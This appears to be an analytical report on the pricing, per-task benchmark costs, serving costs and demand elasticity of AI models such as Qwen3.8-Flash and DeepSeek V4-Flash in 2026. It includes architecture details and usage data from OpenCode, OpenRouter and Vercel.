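V4-Flash's cost per task rose sevenfold because DeepSeek raised its price in August and the tests later changed. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a cost of $0.03 per task at the old price. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, from the same company, gives $0.11 after the price increase but before the new tests. The price increase therefore multiplied the cost by nearly four, and the change of tests doubled it again.

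The first jump also confirms that the later figures use peak prices, since DeepSeek's off-peak prices rose too little to explain a nearly fourfold increase.

The tests alone seem to account for the whole increase in GPT-5.6 Luna's cost, from $0.05 to $0.18. The GLM-5.3-Flash comparison is less certain because Eden AI published the $0.09 figure during Zhipu's half-price offer and may have used the discounted price.

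Scores fell as the tests became harder. The same V4-Flash model scored 52 on version 4.1 of the tests and 35 on version 4.3. Flash-Next's scores of 40 here and 29 in the previous section differ for the same reason.

### Price and bill moving separately

The September version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash generated about 89,000 tokens per task, 62% more than V4-Pro. TMTPost reported that the October update cut the model's cost in Artificial Analysis' tests from $0.40 to $0.26 per task without a change in prices. Output accounted for only $0.11 of the earlier cost at peak prices, so part of the $0.14 saving must have come from less reprocessing of input or more cache hits.

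The size of that saving is uncertain. Before the update, Artificial Analysis listed the September version at $0.27 per task, with the same 89,000 output tokens. The $0.40 figure may come from a different version of the tests or a later estimate of the cache-hit rate. If both of TMTPost's figures were calculated the same way, the cost did fall, but comparing $0.26 with the earlier $0.27 would suggest almost no saving.

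MiniMax made a similar claim for M3.1 Flash. By the company's own figure, the model cut the overall cost of agent tasks by 70% compared with its predecessor, although the list price was unchanged.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was priced about a third lower per token than K3, but its cost per task was almost the same, at about $2.11. If the mix of tokens was similar, the new model must have used about 50% more of them. Customers still got a better model for roughly the same cost per task.

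The faster version of K3.1 Pro costs twice as much per token as the standard version. But on version 5 of the tests, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists it at $4.42 per task, only 20% more than the standard version's $3.68. The faster version takes about 16 minutes per task, compared with 40 for the standard one. The small difference in cost per task suggests that the faster version had more cache hits or used fewer tokens.

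Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's flagship, has the widest gap between list price and measured cost per task. Artificial Analysis measured it at $10.03 per task on version 5, nearly three times as much as K3.1 Pro, even though its output price is 40% lower. It also scored 12 points lower. A customer comparing the two models by list price would therefore wrongly expect Qwen3.8-Max to cost less for long agent tasks.

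### Alibaba's claims and independent scores

The independent results look better than Alibaba's claim that Qwen3.8-Flash performs about as well as Qwen3.7-Plus. On version 4.3, Flash-Next, which has 180 billion parameters (6 billion active), scored 40. Artificial Analysis reported the same score for the open-weight Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the size of Alibaba's flagship. On version 5, Qwen3.8-Max scored higher than Flash-Next.

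Much less evidence was available at launch. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, found only one independent test that covered both Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. On that test, which simulates a bank's customer service, GLM scored 47% and Flash-Next 45%. The results that Alibaba and Zhipu published themselves came from different sets of benchmarks, so customers couldn't compare them directly.

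A model's results on the same benchmark can differ a lot. DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro solved 87.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal. The testing firms Artificial Analysis and Vals AI measured 78.7% and 54.7%, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*. Each of the three used a different harness, the program that gives the model its tools and passes the results back. A company usually knows which harness suits its model, so its reported score may be higher than what customers get with their own harnesses.

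The results support Alibaba's claim about price less well than its claim about ability. Alibaba advertised Qwen3.8-Flash at a third of DeepSeek's peak price, but Flash-Next cost 68% more per task than V4-Flash at peak prices and over three times as much as V4-Flash at off-peak prices. Flash-Next did score five points higher, so these costs are not for work of equal quality. V4.1 Flash, released two weeks later, scored within a point of Flash-Next and cost 27% less even at peak prices.

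### Other workloads, failed attempts and waiting

These comparisons apply to long agent tasks, mostly in English. They are a poor guide to the cost of simple requests, where the number of tokens depends largely on the customer's text. Eden AI calculated that a thousand requests, each with 10,000 input and 3,000 output tokens, would cost $5.60 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The same requests would cost $2.91 with Qwen3.8-Flash at Alibaba's overseas price, about half as much, whereas in the benchmark tasks Luna cost half as much as Qwen.

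Cost per task also includes tasks the model fails. DoiT, a cloud-cost management company, suggests dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate:

$$\text{cost per solved task} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

On the hard terminal tasks, Flash-Next succeeded 25% of the time, V4.1 Flash 27% and Sonnet 5 5%. Dividing each model's average cost per task by its success rate gives a cost per solved task of roughly $1.48 for Flash-Next, $1.00 for V4.1 Flash at peak prices and $36 for Sonnet 5. Terminal tasks may cost more or less than the average task, however. The estimates also assume that checking results is free and that every retry has the same chance of success, though some tasks are too hard for a model to solve however many times it tries.

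Flash-Next also takes longer, at about 24 minutes per task compared with 7 for Sonnet 5. The two write at similar speeds, and most of the difference comes from Flash-Next writing more. It saves $1.42 per task but adds 17 minutes, so it is cheaper overall only if waiting costs less than about $5 an hour. A company running jobs overnight may not mind the delay, but a programmer waiting for each result probably would.

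V4.1 Flash took about 5 minutes per task in the same comparison that gave its cost as $0.27. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* lists about 7 minutes for the same model. Even 7 minutes is less than a third of Flash-Next's time, so neither cost nor speed would have given a customer running agents a reason to choose Alibaba's model.

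## What it costs to serve the model

Alibaba's price probably covers the cost of serving Qwen3.8-Flash if the company runs the model on recent Nvidia chips. Serving cost includes hardware, power and running data centres, but not training or research. For long agent sessions, the price is two to three times the cost on Nvidia's B300, about equal to the cost on the older H200, and far below the cost on the H100. Short requests look profitable even on older chips. The biggest uncertainty is which chips Alibaba uses.

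### How the design saves computation and memory

Alibaba's technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qiu, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes Flash-Next, which probably costs about the same to run as the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash.

Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 6 billion of them for each token. Each of its 48 layers contains 512 small networks called experts, and a router picks only the 10 that best suit the token. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), the experts hold 120.8 billion of the parameters, so each token uses about 2.4 billion of those. The rest of the 6 billion are in parts of the network that every token passes through.

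A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so a token takes about 12 billion operations instead of the 250 billion it would take if every parameter were active. The server still has to keep all 125 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

The second saving comes from how the model handles earlier text. In a standard model, every layer stores a record of all the tokens so far, called the KV cache, and compares each new token with the whole record. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the total work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the length. Providers reuse this cache when there is a cache hit.

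In Flash-Next, 36 of the 48 layers compress the earlier text into a table of numbers whose size never changes. The method is called Gated DeltaNet. For each token, the layer computes a key $k$, which acts as an address, and a value $v$, which is the content to remember. It then updates the table $S$:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the text. $\alpha$ controls how quickly old content fades, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the layer writes new content. The subtracted term removes some of what the table already held at that address, so repeated content replaces the old entry instead of being added to it.

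A table of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text, so the other 12 layers store the full record. Based on the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists for the model, that record takes about 25 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 2.5 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. If all 48 layers stored a full record, the total would be 9.8 gigabytes. The fixed-size tables add about 0.1 gigabytes, however long the conversation is. A chip can therefore hold nearly four times as many long conversations in the same amount of memory.

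Those 12 layers also use sparse attention, so they read only part of the record. Each layer groups earlier tokens in fours and gives each group a quick relevance score. It then reads the 512 highest-scoring groups in full, which is 2,048 tokens, or about 2% of a 100,000-token conversation. The layer still has to score every group, so the work keeps growing with the conversation's length, but much more slowly than if it read every token.

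Qiu and colleagues found that, with a million tokens of context, sparse attention was 7.6 times faster when the model reads input and 4.9 times faster when it writes output. The gains start at about 64,000 tokens. A whole request speeds up by less because attention is only one part of the model. Sparse attention also doesn't shrink the stored record, because the model may need any part of it for a later token.

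The last part is a lookup table of 51 billion parameters, which brings the total to 176 billion. It holds information about short runs of two or three tokens, such as common phrases. Each token uses only 16 rows of the table. The text determines which rows, so the server can fetch them in advance from ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the fast memory on AI chips.

The SGLang team (2026), which develops an open-source program for running models, reported that moving the table to ordinary memory freed 23 gibibytes on each H200 chip and raised KV cache capacity by 79%, with no loss of speed. The speed test had at most four requests running at once, but a busy provider would have many more.

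Flash-Next also generates several tokens at a time. A small extra network drafts the next few tokens, and the main network checks them all in one pass. SemiAnalysis measured an average of 3.24 tokens per pass with reasoning switched off.

### Savings in training and in serving

Alibaba said that the model needed about a ninth of the training cost of Qwen3.7-Plus, according to OODAloop, a technology news site. According to the technical report, Flash-Next has about a third as many active parameters (6 billion instead of 17 billion), and Alibaba trained it on about a third as many tokens, so training took about a ninth of the computation. This figure covers only the main training run, not the failed experiments and smaller test models that came before.

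Only one of those thirds makes the model cheaper to serve, because a request takes the same amount of computation whether Alibaba trained the model on ten trillion tokens or thirty. Qiu and colleagues say the model costs much less to serve than the earlier one, but they give no figure.

The price fell by about as much as the model's size. After the August cut, Qwen3.8-Flash cost 40% of Qwen3.7-Plus's list price for input and 34% for output. It has 35% as many active parameters and, excluding the lookup table, 31% as many in total. If serving costs fell in the same proportion, Alibaba could have lowered the price this far and kept roughly the same percentage margin, so the lower price wouldn't imply a heavier subsidy. But this doesn't show that Qwen3.7-Plus was profitable.

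### SemiAnalysis's measurements

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that measured the value of subscriptions, also runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of what AI models cost to serve. Its AgentX test replays recorded sessions of programmers working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the replay keeps the length and timing of each request, the pauses while tools run and the overlap between one request and the next. The text itself is artificial, so the test measures the cost of running the model but not the quality of its work.

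After a warm-up, SemiAnalysis counts the tokens a chip processes in an hour and divides the hourly cost of the chip by that number. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the formula:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{cost per chip-hour} \times 1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}600 \times \text{tokens per second per chip}}$$

The hourly cost is an estimate for a very large cloud company that owns its chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *Total cost of ownership*, such estimates can include networking, power, cooling, financing and maintenance as well as the chip.

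The B300 figures below are from SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B*, and the others are from a second SemiAnalysis comparison of the same model. Speed is the rate at which each user receives output.

| Chip | Precision of weights | Cost per chip-hour | Cost per million tokens at 71 to 74 tokens per second | At 104 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 4-bit | $2.26 | $0.008 | $0.009 |
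| H200 | 8-bit | $1.22 | $0.022 | $0.025 |
| H100 | 8-bit | $1.17 | $0.066 | $0.066 |

These costs must be per total token, input and output combined, although the page describes them as costs per output token. SemiAnalysis gives a throughput of 72,091 tokens per second for each B300 when users receive 100 tokens per second, with about 13 agents running. Thirteen agents at that speed would receive about 1,300 tokens per second, so the other 70,000 or so must be input, most of it from the cache. *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B*, SemiAnalysis' equivalent page for an older Alibaba model, states that the cost is per total token.

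The first cost column probably best matches Alibaba's service. In the earlier comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, Flash-Next generated about 74 tokens per second.

The H200 costs only 4% more per hour than the H100 and computes at the same speed, but it processes three times as many tokens in this test, probably because it has 141 gigabytes of fast memory to the H100's 80. That leaves it far more room for stored conversations once the model is loaded. When a conversation no longer fits, the server has to fetch it from slower memory or compute it again. The B300 has even more memory, and it can run a 4-bit version of the model that takes about half the space.

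SemiAnalysis collected these results when the software for running the model was only days old. Costs will probably fall as the software improves. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan, Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), a report on the benchmark, describes a change to how SGLang stores the fixed-size tables of Gated DeltaNet, which raised throughput by 11% in one test.

### Alibaba's revenue for the same tokens

To compare these costs with Alibaba's price, we need to know what Alibaba would charge for the same mix of tokens. That takes several assumptions:

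- Customers pay the reduced Beijing list price with no discounts, and a dollar is worth 6.8 yuan.
- The test used the version of the dataset that leaves out requests above 256,000 tokens. Quilici and colleagues used it for Qwen3.5, which has the same context limit.
- Output makes up 0.42% of all tokens. The median request in that dataset has 88,768 input tokens and 376 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, but the true share may be higher because a few requests have very long outputs.
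- Between 90% and 99% of input tokens are cache hits. The hit rate was 99% in the larger collection from which SemiAnalysis chose its sessions, and 92.4% in the SGLang test above.
- Alibaba bills all of these as cache hits and charges nothing for storage.
- Its chips are as busy as they were in the test and cost as much per hour as SemiAnalysis estimates.

With 95% cache hits, the revenue in yuan per million tokens is:

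$$0.9958 \times (0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.8) + 0.0042 \times 2.7 = 0.146$$

That is $0.021, almost the same as the agent bill calculated earlier from list prices. The table shows serving cost as a share of revenue, so anything above 100% is a loss. It uses the costs at 71 to 74 tokens per second.

| Cache hits, share of input | Revenue per million tokens | B300 | H200 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
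| 90% | $0.027 | 30% | 83% | 248% |
| 95% | $0.021 | 37% | 103% | 308% |
| 99% | $0.017 | 46% | 127% | 381% |

On B300s, Alibaba would keep between 54% and 70% of its revenue after serving costs. On H200s it would be near break-even, and on H100s it would lose money at any plausible hit rate. At the overseas price it would earn about 15% more revenue, enough to cover serving costs on H200s at a 95% hit rate.

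The assumption that the chips stay busy is probably the most generous to Alibaba. A provider has to own enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them sit idle at night. At a 95% hit rate, a B300 would have to be busy about 37% of the time to pay for itself. DeepSeek's peak prices ease this problem, but Alibaba charges the same price at all hours.

The overnight cut of 27 August lowered revenue on this mix by only about 7%. Cutting the cache-hit price to match DeepSeek's current 0.02 yuan would have lowered it much further, to about $0.010 at a 95% hit rate. That would barely cover the cost on a B300 and would be less than half the cost on an H200. This may be why Alibaba cut the price of fresh input but not the price of cache hits.

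DeepSeek can charge less for cache hits partly because its model is cheaper to run. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of V4.1 Flash at $0.004 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300s and $0.006 on AMD's MI355X. Those figures are for a slower service, at 50 tokens per second, so they overstate DeepSeek's advantage somewhat. On the same mix with 95% cache hits, DeepSeek's off-peak price brings in about $0.013 per million tokens. Serving on B300s would then cost 32% of its revenue, compared with 37% for Alibaba. DeepSeek's much lower price for agents therefore doesn't imply a thinner margin.

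### Short requests, and what DeepSeek and Xiaomi have disclosed

SemiAnalysis has tested Flash-Next only on agent sessions. For short requests, the best evidence is a day of operating figures that DeepSeek published in early 2025 for V3 and R1, its main models at the time. DeepSeek ran them on eight-chip servers of H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Each server handling input processed about 73,700 tokens per second, 56% of them cache hits, and each server generating output produced about 14,800.

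This works out at roughly 4,000 fresh input tokens or 1,850 output tokens per second for each chip. At SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.17 per hour for an H100, a million fresh input tokens would cost $0.08 and a million output tokens $0.18. A million tokens in the earlier mix of one-off requests (90% fresh input and 10% output) would cost about $0.09 to serve, compared with the $0.146 Alibaba charges.

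Qwen3.8-Flash should cost well below $0.09 to serve, because it has 6 billion active parameters, while DeepSeek's models had 37 billion. Alibaba's price would cover that cost. DeepSeek's requests were mostly short, averaging about 5,000 tokens of context, so they provide little evidence about the cost of long agent sessions.

DeepSeek also compared its costs with its potential revenue, assuming that a chip cost $2 an hour and every customer paid the full R1 price. Each chip would then have brought in almost $13 an hour, more than six times its cost. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower because its app was free, V3 was priced lower than R1, and it gave discounts at night.

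An H200 running Qwen3.8-Flash for agents would bring in about $1.20 an hour at a 95% cache hit rate. DeepSeek's old margin can't be used to estimate what providers earn now, because prices have fallen a lot since early 2025 and agents mostly buy the cheapest type of token.

Xiaomi has said that it roughly breaks even at the prices it set for its MiMo models in May. If it counts only chips and power, those prices cover the cost of serving the models but leave nothing for research. If it also counts research, it must earn a healthy margin over serving costs on each token. On either reading, a provider can charge very little without losing money on every request. But Xiaomi has an obvious interest in making its prices look sustainable, and its costs may differ from Alibaba's.

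### What other hosts charge

Companies that host the published weights offer a second test. They have to pay for chips but don't have to recover Alibaba's research spending. If several independent hosts could make a profit at Alibaba's price, that price would probably be above the cost of serving the model.

For one-off requests, the host Featherless charges almost the same as Alibaba's overseas service. This fits the estimate that short requests are profitable.

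Featherless charges more than Alibaba for agent use because its cache-hit price is higher. The agent mix with 95% hits would bring in $0.038 per million tokens, which is 77% more than at Alibaba's Beijing price and comfortably above the cost on H200s. But the median request in SemiAnalysis's dataset is almost three times as long as Featherless's context limit, so Featherless's price doesn't show whether anyone can serve long agent sessions at Alibaba's rates.

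One host's list price is weak evidence of what the model costs to serve. New hosts often charge less than their costs to attract customers, and a listed price doesn't show how many tokens the host sells at that price. Featherless also counts the model as four "concurrent units", which suggests that some of its customers pay for capacity instead of tokens.

Promotional prices can be a very misleading guide to the cost of serving a model. Zhipu's launch offer for GLM-5.3-Flash was half the later list price, so treating the offer as a ceiling on the cost would have put that ceiling at half the list price. Hosts also charge widely different prices for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, and these can't all be close to the cost of serving it unless the hosts' costs vary just as much.

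### Scarce and less efficient chips

The favourable estimate for agents depends on Nvidia's B300 chips, and Alibaba may not have any in Beijing, where it charges its lowest price. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, but SemiAnalysis hasn't published results for this model on them. One clue about Alibaba's hardware comes from Quilici and colleagues, who report that the main Qwen team doesn't use ATOM, AMD's software for running models, in production, although a small advertising unit at Alibaba does. Alibaba could still be using older Nvidia chips or Chinese ones.

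If a chip cost as much per hour as an H200 but processed half as many tokens, the cost would double to $0.044 per million tokens, about twice what Alibaba earns from agents at a 95% hit rate. For Alibaba to break even at that rate, a chip that costs $1.20 an hour has to process about 15,500 tokens per second, slightly more than an H200 processes in the test.

Caching also works less well with less memory. Quilici and colleagues compared the B300 with the B200, which has two thirds as much memory, on DeepSeek's flagship model. With 384 agents running, the B300 server read 91% of input from its fast memory. With 196 agents, the B200 server read only 73% from fast memory and fetched almost 20% from slower memory.

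A memory shortage should affect Flash-Next less than most models, because its lookup table can be kept elsewhere and most of its layers store little. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* used a compressed copy of 115 gibibytes, 48 of which stayed in ordinary memory, and a version of the software for two older generations of Nvidia chips. This shows that the model can run on modest hardware, but not that serving agents on it would be cheap.

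Scarcity raises the cost of serving a model even for a company with good chips, because it could use each chip for something else. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic 2* (2026) found that cloud companies charged an average of $7.80 an hour for a B200 in July, more than three times SemiAnalysis's figure for the hourly cost of owning a B300. Rents for older chips have also risen. *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, by the investment firm Galaxy, reported sharp increases for the H100 after recent releases of open-weight models.

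A host that paid $7.80 an hour and got B300 performance would spend about $0.028 per million tokens, so it would lose money on agents at Alibaba's Beijing price even with a 90% hit rate. Alibaba is a cloud company, so it can rent chips out as well as use them. At a 95% hit rate, a B300 that served agents non-stop would earn Alibaba about $6 an hour. This is well above the $2.26 an hour it costs to own the chip, but less than a customer would pay to rent the weaker B200 on demand.

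## How developers responded when prices changed

In August 2026, programmers using the coding tool OpenCode cut their use of DeepSeek's V4-Flash by more than half after DeepSeek raised its rates, and a free model from an unnamed company became popular within days. These shifts may overstate how sensitive programmers are to price, because several other things changed that month and economic studies find a much weaker response.

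### August 2026 on OpenCode

OpenCode is a coding agent that lets programmers choose among many companies' models. In one week in mid-June, V4-Flash processed 7.2 trillion tokens on OpenCode, about a trillion a day, according to OpenCode's *Model Data*. Its use later rose from about 3 trillion tokens a day to about 18 trillion in August, then fell by more than half after the price rise on 17 August.

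On 20 August an anonymous developer released a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenCode and OpenRouter. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, from DeepLearning.AI, reported that it offered up to 100 trillion free tokens a day for a week. Early clues, such as how it split text into tokens, pointed to Zhipu, and the model turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash. It processed 44 trillion tokens in six days, about 7.3 trillion a day.

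Programmers seem to have left V4-Flash because its price rose, and many of them seem to have switched to the free model. To judge how strong a response that would be, we need a measure that accounts for the size of the price change.

### Price elasticity

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount customers buy divided by the percentage change in price. If a provider raises its price by 10%, from 1.00 to 1.10 yuan per million tokens, and a customer cuts its use by 5%, from 100 million tokens to 95 million, the elasticity is −0.5 and the customer's bill rises from 100 to 104.5 yuan. If the customer cuts its use by 20%, the elasticity is −2 and the bill falls to 88 yuan. At an elasticity of −1, the provider's revenue hardly changes.

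For large changes, economists usually use logarithms:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(Q_2/Q_1)}{\ln(P_2/P_1)}$$

Here $Q$ is the quantity and $P$ is the price, before and after the change. For the agent mix used earlier, V4-Flash's price roughly doubled off-peak and quadrupled at peak. If use fell by half, the elasticity was about −1.0 using the off-peak price and −0.5 using the peak price.

An elasticity of −1 would have suited DeepSeek, which was short of chips. The company would have earned the same revenue from half as many tokens and freed the chips that had processed the rest.

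### Other changes in August

V4-Flash's usage rose sixfold after DeepSeek released a much better version of the model on 31 July at the old price. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, the new version solved 82.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 61.8% for the preview. Some of the people who rushed to try it would probably have stopped using it even if the price had not risen. DeepSeek's advance warning of the price rise may also have led some developers to finish large jobs early, which would have made the later fall in usage look bigger.

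Many OpenCode users don't pay by the token. OpenCode Go, a $10 monthly subscription, at first covered up to $60 of model use, according to the AI vendor Haimaker. Within hours of DeepSeek publishing its new rates, OpenCode halved the V4-Flash allowance to $30. Subscribers complained, and OpenCode restored the allowance the next day.

If OpenCode counts use at DeepSeek's list prices, even the restored $60 allowance covered only about 3.2 billion tokens of the agent mix at the new off-peak price, down from about 6.5 billion before the rise. A subscriber who always used the full allowance would have used about half as many tokens without choosing to, so part of the fall may reflect rationing rather than switching.

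Ox Alpha also makes the later figures hard to interpret. It was free, so its popularity is weak evidence of how customers choose between two paid models. By mid-October, OpenCode's latest count for GLM-5.3-Flash, the paid version, was only 2.4 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*. If that count covers a week, which seems likely given the size of the other figures, daily use was about 5% of what it had been when the model was free. Most of the demand seems to have been for free tokens, though the comparison is rough because Ox Alpha's total may include use on OpenRouter.

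### Large swings without a price change

OpenCode's daily figures for September and October are a useful check because they include long periods when DeepSeek didn't change its prices. The averages below are calculated from OpenCode's *DeepSeek*, which counts all the company's models together.

| 2026 | Average tokens per day | DeepSeek's prices and models |
|---|---|---|
| 2–9 September | 3.8 trillion | August prices |
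| 14–20 September | 10.4 trillion | V4.1 Flash on sale from 10 September at lower prices |
| 28 September–4 October | 6.4 trillion | No price change |
| 19–25 October | 17.9 trillion | No price change, V4.1 Flash updated on 17 October |

Use nearly tripled after DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash, while the off-peak agent bill fell by 36%. These changes imply a price elasticity of −2.3, but that overstates the effect of price because V4.1 Flash was also a better model.

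Use then fell by almost 40% in two weeks and nearly tripled again by late October, while list prices stayed the same. China's National Day holiday, which begins on 1 October, may explain part of the dip, but use had been falling since 22 September. Use was already rising strongly in October before DeepSeek updated the model. Given swings of this size, a fall by half in August is, on its own, weak evidence of a response to price.

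The September recovery came more from heavier use than from new users. Between 9 and 17 September, daily users rose from 87,000 to 140,000, while tokens per user doubled from about 43 million to 86 million. Counting tokens alone would therefore exaggerate how many people switched back to DeepSeek.

Use of other models changed even more abruptly. In one week in the autumn, use of MiniMax M3.1 Flash on OpenCode fell by 93%, according to OpenCode. This may be because a free trial ended.

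### Qwen3.8-Flash after launch

Alibaba's low price did not make Qwen3.8-Flash popular on OpenCode, where it wasn't among the ten most-used models in November. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash led with 168 trillion tokens, followed by Tencent's Hy4-Flash with 21 trillion and GLM-5.3-Flash with 7 trillion. GPT-6 Luna was tenth with 1.1 trillion, so Qwen3.8-Flash had less than 1% of V4.1 Flash's volume. In mid-October, Qwen3.8-Flash was also not among the models ranked 8th to 17th, and the 17th had 348 billion tokens.

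Alibaba's other models were also little used there. In early September, the mid-range Qwen3.7-Plus ranked 21st, with 0.3% of tokens, and the flagship Qwen3.8-Max ranked 26th, with 0.1%, according to OpenCode's *Qwen3.7 Plus* (2026) and *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026). Cache hits made up 92% and 95% of their input, respectively.

That share of cache hits probably explains part of Alibaba's problem, since Qwen3.8-Flash is relatively expensive for long agent tasks. These figures don't cover Alibaba Cloud's own customers in China, who may use the model much more.

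### What economists have estimated

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The main difficulty was that better models usually cost more. If people buy many tokens from an expensive model because it is good, a simple comparison of price and usage will make them look indifferent to price.

They avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. The model is identical, so differences in its quality can't explain why one host sells more than another. They had 32,539 daily observations of hosts' prices and token volumes, and also controlled for speed, waiting time and context length.

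The estimated elasticity was −0.55 without adjusting for differences between models and −1.08 when comparing hosts of the same model. It was −1.11 after also allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity.

A host that cut its price by 10% would therefore sell about 11% or 12% more tokens. That is surprisingly few, given that the hosts sell the same model and OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between them. Even this figure may overstate how much customers care about price, because OpenRouter's software often picks the host for them, partly on price.

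Demirer and colleagues expected the elasticity for the whole market to be much smaller, because total use doesn't change when customers move from one host to another. They concluded that price cuts were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run, but did not rule out a larger effect over several years as firms find new uses for AI. Morgan Stanley's analysts were more optimistic in an August note, according to Wallstreetcn, and expected cheaper open models to increase total demand for computing.

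*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found almost no response to price. A 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. But the study compared different models with each other, a problem Demirer and colleagues tried to avoid. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was both expensive and heavily used. Including it flattens the trend but doesn't show that its customers would have ignored a price rise.

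The newest estimates are from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, who followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter each week from February 2024 to October 2026. They combined token volumes with prices and test results from Artificial Analysis. The core of their model is:

$$\ln s_i - \ln s_0 = \theta k_i - \lambda \ln p_i + \text{other factors}$$

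Here $s_i$ is a version's share of tokens, $s_0$ is the share of free and unmatched models, $k_i$ is the version's ability, and $p_i$ is its price. The coefficient $\lambda$ measures sensitivity to price, and $\theta$ measures sensitivity to ability. For a model with a small share, the elasticity is roughly $-\lambda$.

Zhang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at 0.69, mostly by comparing cheap and expensive models of similar measured ability. When developers changed the list prices of closed models, the full response was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.49.

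| Study | Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | All models, regardless of quality | about −0.06 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model | −1.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models of similar measured ability | about −0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same closed model after a price change | −0.87 |

These estimates probably understate slightly how much developers respond to price. At an elasticity between 0 and −1, a company could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and still earn more revenue, so a profitable seller would soon do so. Zhang and colleagues worked backwards from companies' margins and got elasticities of roughly −1.4 to −1.9. A company might still keep its price that low early on to win customers. Zhang and colleagues describe V4-Flash's old price as a promotional launch price that DeepSeek raised once people had adopted the model.

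They also found that developers switch slowly. About a third of the response to a price change comes within three weeks, and half within five and a half weeks, because customers have to test a new model on their own work. By these estimates, doubling a price would reduce use by about 18% after three weeks and 45% eventually. On 2 September, 16 days after DeepSeek's price rise, all its models together had 4.5 trillion tokens on OpenCode, a quarter of V4-Flash's August peak. Either OpenCode's users are far more sensitive to price than OpenRouter's, or most of that fall had other causes, and probably both are true.

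In the same study, a model's ability affected its share much more than its price did. Halving a model's price would multiply its share by about 1.6, while raising its ability by one standard deviation (a measure of how much models typically differ) would multiply it by about 15. New versions from rivals accounted for about four fifths of the share that a leading model lost in its first year, and price changes on older models accounted for almost none.

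By these estimates, Alibaba's overnight cut wouldn't have attracted many customers. It lowered bills by about 6% for agents and 18% for one-off requests. At an elasticity of −0.87, use would eventually rise by about 5% and 18%, leaving revenue slightly lower in both cases. Extra API revenue is therefore an unlikely motive unless Alibaba's customers are unusually sensitive to price. The company may have wanted publicity or new cloud customers.

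Zhang and colleagues think OpenRouter's customers are the most price-sensitive part of the market, since large companies with negotiated contracts don't buy there. Azure's customers seem less likely to switch models. Demirer and colleagues found that over half of them used only one model in any given month, and that most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use.

### Tokens and spending on Vercel

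Vercel, an American cloud platform for developers, runs a gateway that passes requests from finished applications to models from many companies. According to its figures, cheap models account for most of the gateway's usage but only a small share of the spending.

| 2026 | Models | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price per token relative to all other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Open-weight | 29% | under 4% | about a tenth or less |
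| August | Open-weight | 56% | 14% | about an eighth |
| September | DeepSeek only | 58% | 6.6% | about a twentieth |

The June figures are from Huxiu's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026), the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the September figures from TMTPost. The last column is calculated from the two shares.

Open-weight models nearly doubled their share of tokens between June and August, even though DeepSeek raised its prices in mid-August. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August. Customers had moved towards cheaper models, and OpenAI had cut its prices just before the month began. If DeepSeek's price increase drove customers away, the effect was too small to reverse either trend.

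This was a large change from 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled an average of 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost six times as much as open ones. Since open models were already much cheaper, developers probably switched to them later more because the models improved than because prices fell further.

DeepSeek itself received less than the 6.6% of spending that went to its models, because other companies also host them and keep what their customers pay. Part of the twentyfold price gap may come from DeepSeek's customers getting more cache hits.

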